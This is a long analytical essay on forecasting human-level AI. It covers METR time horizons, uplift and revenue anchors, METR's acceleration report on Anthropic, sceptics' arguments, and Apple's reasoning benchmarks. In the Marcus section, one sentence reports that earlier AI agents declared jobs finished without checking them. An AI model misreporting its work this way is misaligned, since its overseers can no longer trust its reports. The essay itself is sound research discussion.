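The extrapolation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but it may not. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth showed no sign of levelling off. But much of the recent speed probably came from reinforcement learning. Developers have raised its share of training compute from a tiny fraction in 2024 to a majority now, and they can't repeat that increase. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's enlarged set of tasks, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. The calculation that uses a seven-month doubling time also ends in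 2030, when growth in the inputs to AI development may be slowing.

Others expect the trend to speed up. A model that can complete a month-long project may already have most of the skills for a year-long one, in which case later doublings would take less time than earlier ones.

The calculation also extends the trend far past METR's data, since 167 hours is about ten times the 16-hour limit of its reliable measurements. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task.

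Even the existing measurements are noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at the recent pace.

### How far METR's tasks resemble real work

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do any eight hours of professional work. The people it times are new to the project, like new hires, so they take longer than someone who knows it well. Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, since they involve no colleagues and a program can check the answers. When people judge the whole result instead, the agents do substantially worse. METR's *Notes* describe one such check on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written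 solutions that passed the automatic tests.

Horizons also differ between subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to fields such as self-driving and computer use. METR found that horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several factors of ten. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so a field whose horizon is a tenth of software's is about 13 months behind at the recent pace, or 23 months at the old one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models drove the acceleration, mostly in subjects where answers are easy to check.

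Nathan Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks seldom penalize mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. Much of this is fair criticism of the absolute numbers, but it weakens the evidence for the trend less, because METR tests old and new models on the same tasks, with the same human times.

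Better evidence has been available since September 2026, when AI companies began to publish how often their agents succeed at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best models complete about 80% of METR's tasks of that length. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real work is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

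Naam says that the usual projections overstate OpenAI's real horizon 33-fold, a figure he gets by comparing the 16 minutes with a projection for the newest models. Against the measured three hours, the gap is about elevenfold. He also notes earlier estimates that an expert in the relevant field might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Most of the gap may therefore exist because the two organisations had different people in mind when they judged how long a task takes.

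The table repeats the month-of-work calculation with lower starting points, counting from September 2026 in every row.

| Starting 80% horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, on METR's tasks | 5.8 | August 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 1.5 hours, an invented case | 6.8 | December 2028 | September 2030 |
| 16 minutes, Naam's figure for OpenAI | 9.3 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

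A reasoning failure that halves the time horizon delays the date by only one doubling, or four to seven months. Even measuring the horizon on real work at OpenAI instead of METR's tasks delays it by 14 months at the faster growth rate and about two years at the slower one. A failure that slows the growth delays it more, because it lengthens every remaining doubling. If a failure capped the horizon below 167 hours, models would never reach the forecast milestone. Reasoning failures therefore justify a much later date only if they slow the growth or cap the horizon, and a list of tasks that today's models get wrong doesn't establish either.

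Naam argues that the horizon grows more slowly on real work. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show faster growth. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long by October, so the horizon at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI acknowledges that employees may have changed the kind of work they gave the agents as the agents improved, which weakens both comparisons.

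### The AI Futures Model

The first two methods assume that people do the research that improves AI, while the AI Futures Project's model also counts research done by AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model in three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself until it far exceeds the best people. More effective compute makes AI better at research, the research produces better algorithms, and the algorithms raise effective compute again. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions and calculate the probability of each date from the spread of results.

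One especially hard input to estimate is how much effective compute it takes to build the Automated Coder, the project's milestone for the full automation of coding. Nobody can observe that number in advance, so the forecasters use an anchor, a quantity they can track today and extrapolate to a level that seems to fit the milestone.

The dates were originally based on METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this approach has huge weaknesses. It is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how strongly the trend will accelerate, which leads to vastly different dates. In August 2026 the team therefore also began using revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

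Coding uplift is the team's favourite anchor, and a simplified version of the calculation fits on one line. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

uplift after m months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(m/d)

Here u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

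Nobody knows today's uplift. In a METR study, AI sped up programmers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average factor of 4. The next table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only the starting uplift.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings to an uplift of 20 | Automated Coder |
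|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The survey figure is probably much too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be as well off if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but got four hours' work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that this is true. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found the answers to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging their own productivity.

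Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore looks reasonable, though the evidence for it is thin.

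The revenue anchor works similarly. In a simple example from 80,000 Hours, the leading companies earn about $100 billion a year, and if that continues to triple annually, it will reach $10 trillion around 2030. A system that earned that much could probably do most remote work, although 80,000 Hours calls the threshold an order-of-magnitude guess.

Lifland and his co-authors were surprised, and somewhat encouraged, that the three anchors gave quite similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each anchor sets just one number in a model that otherwise stays the same. A different model can give a noticeably different date. In February 2026 Kwa published a simpler model with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

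Automating coding does not speed up all research equally, which limits what forecasters can infer from any coding anchor. If coding is half of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the other half still takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so productivity rises only 1.8-fold. In this kind of model, a reasoning failure can lower the current productivity gain from AI or slow its growth. It can also delay the later stage in which AI takes over research judgement, which could push back the date for human-level AI by years without changing the date for automated coding.

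### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* led the AI Futures Project to change its dates in November. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

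METR's overall estimate was that AI progress had doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers rather than working alone.

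In their November update, Lifland and colleagues turned this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times: 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is added to 1. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's wider range. A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute for experiments.

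In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%. In response, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In half of these, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required the speed-up in May 2026 to have been only 1.2 times, the predicted dates moved later.

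A weakness of this way of updating is that if the model failed to predict the present because of a wrong assumption, the few simulations that happen to match the present may share that assumption. The team looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. It also used several simpler extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One of them gave a date by the end of 2027 even though it assumed that progress would continue at its recent pace, with no further acceleration.

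### Redacted evidence and other explanations

Anthropic's redactions make METR's evidence hard to assess. As thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out, the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for any forecast beyond the next few months. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the coming year, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

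McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping others go faster would increase the risks that worry METR (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway acceleration who said the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who takes the danger very seriously, also called for far more and better evidence.

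Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement using only public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

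Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several weaknesses that METR itself pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

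The acceleration also has other possible explanations. Naam argues that Anthropic's public record partly reflects the company catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But it would mean that less of the acceleration is due to AI, and the 80% share is the part of METR's estimate with the least public support.

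*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the numbers behind the much smaller increase at OpenAI. Progress on the company's internal version of the same kind of index had run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the difference from Anthropic's 1.9 may come from the choice of baseline, because the two comparisons use different starting periods and OpenAI's baseline already includes the rapid gains from the first reasoning models. Still, 17% falls within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted for 2026 before METR's report.

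## The argument that reasoning failures mean a later date

Critics who point to reasoning failures seldom offer a rival calculation. They argue that people can do something AI cannot, and that forecasters who extend trends in compute, revenue or time horizons have left out the work of supplying it. Few critics spell out every step, but in its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Current models fail reasoning tasks that people pass.
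2. They fail because they lack an ability, and not because of something incidental such as a confusing question or a poor harness.
3. Present methods will not supply that ability, however much computing power developers add.
4. Human-level AI requires it.
5. Supplying it will take longer than the forecasts allow.

If all five premises are true, human-level AI will arrive later than forecast. This doesn't follow from any four of them. The table shows what a critic can still conclude after giving up one premise.

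| Premise given up | Weaker conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1. Models fail where people pass | A missing ability would delay human-level AI, but the critic needs some other evidence that one is missing |
| 2. An ability is missing | Models make mistakes that people would not, and clearer questions or a better harness may prevent them |
| 3. Present methods won't supply it | Today's models are below human level, but later ones may reach it on schedule |
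| 4. Human-level AI requires it | Human-level AI arrives on schedule and keeps some strange weaknesses |
| 5. Supplying it will take too long | Human-level AI needs a new idea, which could still come before 2030 |

Several of these weaker positions have supporters. Greg Brockman, who expects a "jagged" AGI, rejects premise 4. Johnson reports for the University of California, San Diego, that four academics there argued in *Nature* that human-level AI is already here. They in effect reject premise 4 too, because if they are right, human-level AI can't require whatever today's models lack. The Cybernews respondents who thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough but was at most five years away reject premise 5.

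Whether premise 5 is true also depends on the forecast in question. The Metaculus median of November 2030 leaves about four years for AI to gain the missing ability, while the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 leaves more than twenty. A critic who thinks the ability is ten years away can object to the 2030 date on that basis, but not to the 2050 one.

The argument works only if all five of its premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about a 33% chance. Even if the argument fails, human-level AI could still come late for other reasons.

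### The sceptics' versions

Gary Marcus has made this argument the longest. In his Royal Society lecture, which R&D World quotes at length, he listed models that could not label the parts of an elephant and that produced five hands when asked for three. He thinks such errors share a structural cause, which is that neural networks often go wrong on material unlike what they learned from. He says he wrote about this in 1998. His 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep learning is hitting a wall*, includes examples from image recognition. One system labelled an apple as an iPod because it had a piece of paper reading "iPod" stuck to it, and another mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplow. His best support for premise 2 is that similar errors have appeared in such different systems.

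To support premise 3, Marcus argues that the benefits of scale are only an observed trend, like Moore's law, and that the trend has begun to fade. His evidence was that Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. That evidence is much weaker now, because the best models' time horizon is more than seven times as long as GPT-5's.

Marcus has since changed his criticism. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) describes a November interview in which he said that AI companies no longer just enlarge their models. He said that since late 2023 they have surrounded the models with conventional programming and avoided admitting it. Marcus had called for a hybrid of this kind in 2022. Researchers call it neurosymbolic AI because it combines a neural network with symbolic AI, the older approach in which people write the rules by hand. Infobae's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming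 assistant. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code's harness, more than 500,000 lines, and university researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around the simple loop that makes a model an agent.

If Marcus is right about this, premise 3 is weaker, because "present methods" already include much of what he said was missing. He can still argue that the companies have built the wrong kind of hybrid, but his old case against neural networks alone doesn't establish that. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, also gives a reason to doubt premise 2. He recalls that until 2025, a model working through ten steps alone would get lost. It reported jobs as finished without checking them and forgot the middle of long ones. Developers corrected faults like these with rules outside the model.

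In an interview reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, Yann LeCun says that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI, because they are enormous memories with good retrieval and do not invent solutions to new problems. A typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. Yet by his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in more raw data than that through sight and touch. He repeated his criticism at a computer vision conference in Malmö in September 2026. According to etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026), he defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems and takes from the psychologist Jean Piaget the idea that people show it when they have to act without the necessary knowledge.

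The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this view, because no model could have retrieved the solution to a Millennium Prize problem that nobody had solved. LeCun's comparison with the child is harder to answer, but it mainly concerns physical skills, which the LEAP and TED-AI definitions exclude.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes the most precise argument for premise 2. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching. Chollet reports that language models tend to give this familiar answer even when the puzzle has been altered so that it makes no sense. He writes that companies patch these failures one at a time, and that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failed answers and supplying better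 ones. Yet a small change to a patched question, he says, makes the model fail again. This suggests that the model has learned an answer without learning the method. Researchers can test this by comparing models' scores on original and altered puzzles.

Chollet also said in 2024 that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He meant that language models were a dead end and had drawn money away from other approaches, as Afifi-Sabet explains in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. This delay is relative to when AGI would otherwise have come, so AGI could still arrive by 2030 even if the delay is ten years. If he is right, though, fewer people have been looking for the missing ideas, which makes premise 5 more plausible.

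A prediction posted online in April 2025 comes closer to stating the whole argument. Its author predicts that on 1 January 2030 AGI will neither exist nor be imminent. The author points to AI's low scores on puzzles that people find easy, and to its everyday mistakes, such as failing to see that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024. The author adds that AGI seems to need deep scientific discoveries, that nothing suggests they are close, and that they could take decades.

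Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, reaches premise 3 without relying on reasoning failures. He argues that today's models succeed because people have already done most of the work. People choose the problem, put it into a well-structured form, design the network and supply the data, leaving only simple computations for the machine. He concludes that such systems cannot have the autonomy that AGI needs. This fairly describes how developers build a model, but it is less clear that it describes an agent that plans its own work, and it doesn't establish how long the remaining dependence on people will last.

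Critics generally say much less in defence of premise 5 than of the other four. Past advances are a rough guide to how long a missing idea might take. *Strong AI isn't here yet* (srconstantin, 2017) argued that human-level AI would need a conceptual breakthrough. It gave two examples of major ones, neural networks in 1957 and backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters) in 1986, or 1974 if one counts an earlier thesis. These came 29 or 17 years apart. The same post lists three minor advances, from 1997, 1998 and 2016. If the missing ability needs another idea as big as backpropagation, 2030 looks too soon, but a minor advance could come at any time. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning seemed not to work before 2023 but was a commercial product in 2024.

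### The AAAI survey

The usual evidence that experts accept premise 3 is a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

In a survey covered in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed the wording to scaling up large language models. Doubting the original, broader claim is more pessimistic, since a respondent could expect language models to fail but another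 current approach to succeed.

The question did not ask for a date. A respondent who expected a new approach in 2027 and AGI in 2029 would have answered "unlikely", just like one who expected neither this century. The question also left people to decide what AGI meant, and Francesca Rossi, who led the study, acknowledges in IBM's *Beyond big models* that people define it differently. It is also hard to say whether reasoning models, which were only months old when the report came out in March 2025, count as a scaled-up version of an existing approach or as a new one.

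The 76% figure may not describe all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. The share who chose AGI was probably also well below 100%.

Other parts of the report express less certainty that something is missing. The chapter on reasoning lists it as an open question whether AGI needs breakthroughs beyond language models and symbolic methods. The chapter on AI with a physical body says that researchers may have some or perhaps most of the building blocks for human-level performance, and it identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far. Only 37.4% of the researchers who answered said that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, so a wrong answer would not by itself convince the rest that a model cannot reason.

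On another question, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It isn't obvious how to measure that share. Marcus regards symbolic AI as simply computer programming, and by that standard a harness of half a million lines of code is a very large symbolic component, even though it uses only a tiny part of the system's computing power.

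Tech Brew (2025) reports a separate survey of AI researchers in which 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Neither survey included a question about dates. The two results are compatible because the earlier survey was about current approaches and this one was about AI research in general.

Expert opinion on such questions also has a poor record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, and cites a 2025 survey about a nearer milestone. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one about a year later. Most of the researchers who answered the AAAI survey in early 2025 accepted premise 3, which is a reason to take it seriously but a weak reason to believe it now.

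### A proof that learning human cognition is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues try to prove mathematically that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. This means the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no real computer could supply them. If the proof is sound, it justifies a late date without evidence from reasoning failures in tests.

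The proof concerns an imaginary engineer with advantages that no real one has. The engineer has perfect samples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including future ones. A suitable program certainly exists, and the engineer only has to find it. The standard for success is also very low. With a reasonable probability, the engineer must find a program A, within some size limit, that satisfies:

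P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in s. The length of the situation's description is n, and ε(n) is a small margin that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show any of ten, a random choice would look human 10% of the time, and the program's choice has to look human slightly more often.

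The proof works by contradiction:

1. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The solver receives pairs, each made of a string of bits and one extra bit. Either some small, efficient program predicts the extra bit every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which.
2. Suppose that a fast method for the engineer's task exists. Feed it these pairs, treating each string as a situation and each extra bit as a behaviour.
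3. Run the method many times, test the resulting programs on fresh pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor exists, and otherwise it does not. The method has quickly solved a problem that has no quick solution, so the method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They call today's systems decoys, which seem human in loose tests and would fail rigorous ones.

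In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the error in step 2. The pairs in that step can follow almost any pattern, including ones that never occur in human behaviour. But a method for learning human behaviour has to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no method can quickly learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

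He also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviours are replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

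Guerzhoy doubts that human behaviour includes arbitrary patterns, though a defender of the proof might argue that it does because people can follow any algorithm. He points out that human working memory is small and that people use pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the training data include the written steps, and the problem is no longer a natural one if they are left out. He adds that a real learning method has built-in tendencies that suit some problems better than others, as the design of image-recognition networks suits photographs. Any repaired proof would have to show that no such tendencies could suit human behaviour.

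Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI impossible, not that it is possible. His objection seems decisive against using the theorem to set a date. The theorem is also narrower than the forecasts. Under its formula, a chess program that finds better moves than any person would counts as a failure, because its moves fall outside B_s. Forecasters mostly define AGI by how well a system performs, and a system can outperform people without resembling them.

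### Other reasons to expect a late date

Critics often combine reasoning failures with other evidence. The April 2025 prediction also cites calm stock markets, no visible productivity gains, and slow progress on self-driving cars. These points may be sound, but they are not all independent. If businesses gain little from AI because it makes mistakes, the weak productivity figures result from the reasoning failures and should not count as separate evidence.

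Regulation and slow adoption can delay the effects of AI even if its reasoning is perfect. Whether they delay human-level AI itself depends on the definition. A law that kept an advanced system off the market would delay AGI as LEAP defines it, because that definition requires commercial availability. The same law would delay TED-AI only if it also slowed research.

Other arguments concern the speed of research. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse) describes a study which found that the biggest improvements in algorithms have depended on large increases in computing power. Even very capable automated researchers might therefore spend much of their time waiting for chips. Research also involves collecting evidence and directing teams, which may be no easier to automate than other work. 80,000 Hours (2025) adds that a recession, a pandemic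 or a war between great powers could interrupt progress.

A critic can also argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* leaves such arguments off its list, because they only undermine the case that current methods will succeed. A forecaster who learns that her evidence was poor should become less certain, but she hasn't learned that human-level AI will arrive late.

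It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from poor reasoning or limited adoption. 80,000 Hours contrasts making an accurate diagnosis, which AI could already do in 2025, with guiding a patient through six months of treatment as their needs change. An AI might guide treatment badly because it misjudges what the patient's new symptoms imply, in which case the five premises apply. But it might also do so because the hospital won't let it see the records or phone the patient, which is an adoption problem that better reasoning would not fix.

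## Whether failed tests show missing reasoning

The critics' first premise is that models fail reasoning tasks that people pass, and their second is that the models fail because they lack an ability. Much of the debate about these premises has been over two studies by Apple researchers, one from 2024 and one from 2025. The models tested are now old, but the dispute shows how hard it is to infer a missing ability from a wrong answer.

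### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Most English speakers understand "The dog that the boy owned barked" at once but get lost in "The cat that the dog that the boy owned chased ran away". They know the grammar of both sentences, but the second takes more working memory than they have. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge to understand it.

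The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should also distinguish performance from competence in machines. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently did expect things to fall.

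A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone suggests three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one of his examples, an image classifier labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". The classifier had to pick a label from a fixed list, which makes the error look less absurd. People who had to choose among such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Another difference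 between people and machines seems to be real. Nine image networks could learn to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but they did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the distinction to language models. It observes that researchers often question a model's successes, since it may have memorised the answers, but seldom question its failures. In one study, people beat language models at judging grammar in deeply nested sentences, but the people had been given instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the question. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people. Too little time to reason can likewise make a model fail at a task it is able to do.

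A defender of AI could misuse this distinction by blaming every failure on the test. To prevent that, testers have to name the obstacle, remove it and retest the model. If the model then succeeds, it had the ability. If it still fails, as Nim did, the critics' second premise gains support.

### School mathematics with small changes

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The best models of 2024 solved about 95% of them, but the benchmark was so popular that its questions might have been in the models' training data.

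The Apple team turned 100 of the questions into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. They generated 50 versions of each question and gave 25 models the resulting 50 tests of 100 questions each. A model that had learned the method should have done about equally well on every test, but Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the model's range on the new tests, which suggests that some had seen the original questions in training.

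The team then made the problems harder. One problem was to find the price of a 60-minute phone call when the rate falls after ten minutes. A harder version adds a second fall in the rate, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Finally, the team added remarks that don't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

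The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

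The drop in scores when names and numbers were changed is weak evidence that the best models lack reasoning. A score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points, so o1-preview's fall to 92.7% could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's original score as exact. They concede that the drops are not statistically significant under a test proposed by their critics, which compares the two sets of questions as separate samples. The small models did very badly on the longer problems, but o1-preview was hardly affected.

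The irrelevant remarks are much better evidence, because they lowered even o1-preview's score by about 15 points. The researchers also put eight worked examples of the same question in the prompt, with different numbers and without the remark, to make the right method clear. Some weaker models improved a lot, but others, including some that did well on the ordinary questions, barely improved. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

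That conclusion is too strong for these results. School problems rarely contain pointless facts, so a reader may assume that every fact matters. Some of the remarks are also ambiguous. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well subtract the donated items. The study gives no scores for people, so it doesn't show how many schoolchildren would have subtracted the kiwis. And o1-preview could hardly have answered 77% of these questions correctly if it had no ability to ignore irrelevant facts. In that model, at least, the ability looks unreliable rather than absent.

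### Puzzles of increasing size

In June 2025 an overlapping team at Apple published a study of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
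- In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to change places by sliding or jumping forward. With N of each colour this takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

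The models had to write out every move without tools. A program checked the moves, and a single illegal one failed the whole attempt. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, the ordinary model it was built on.

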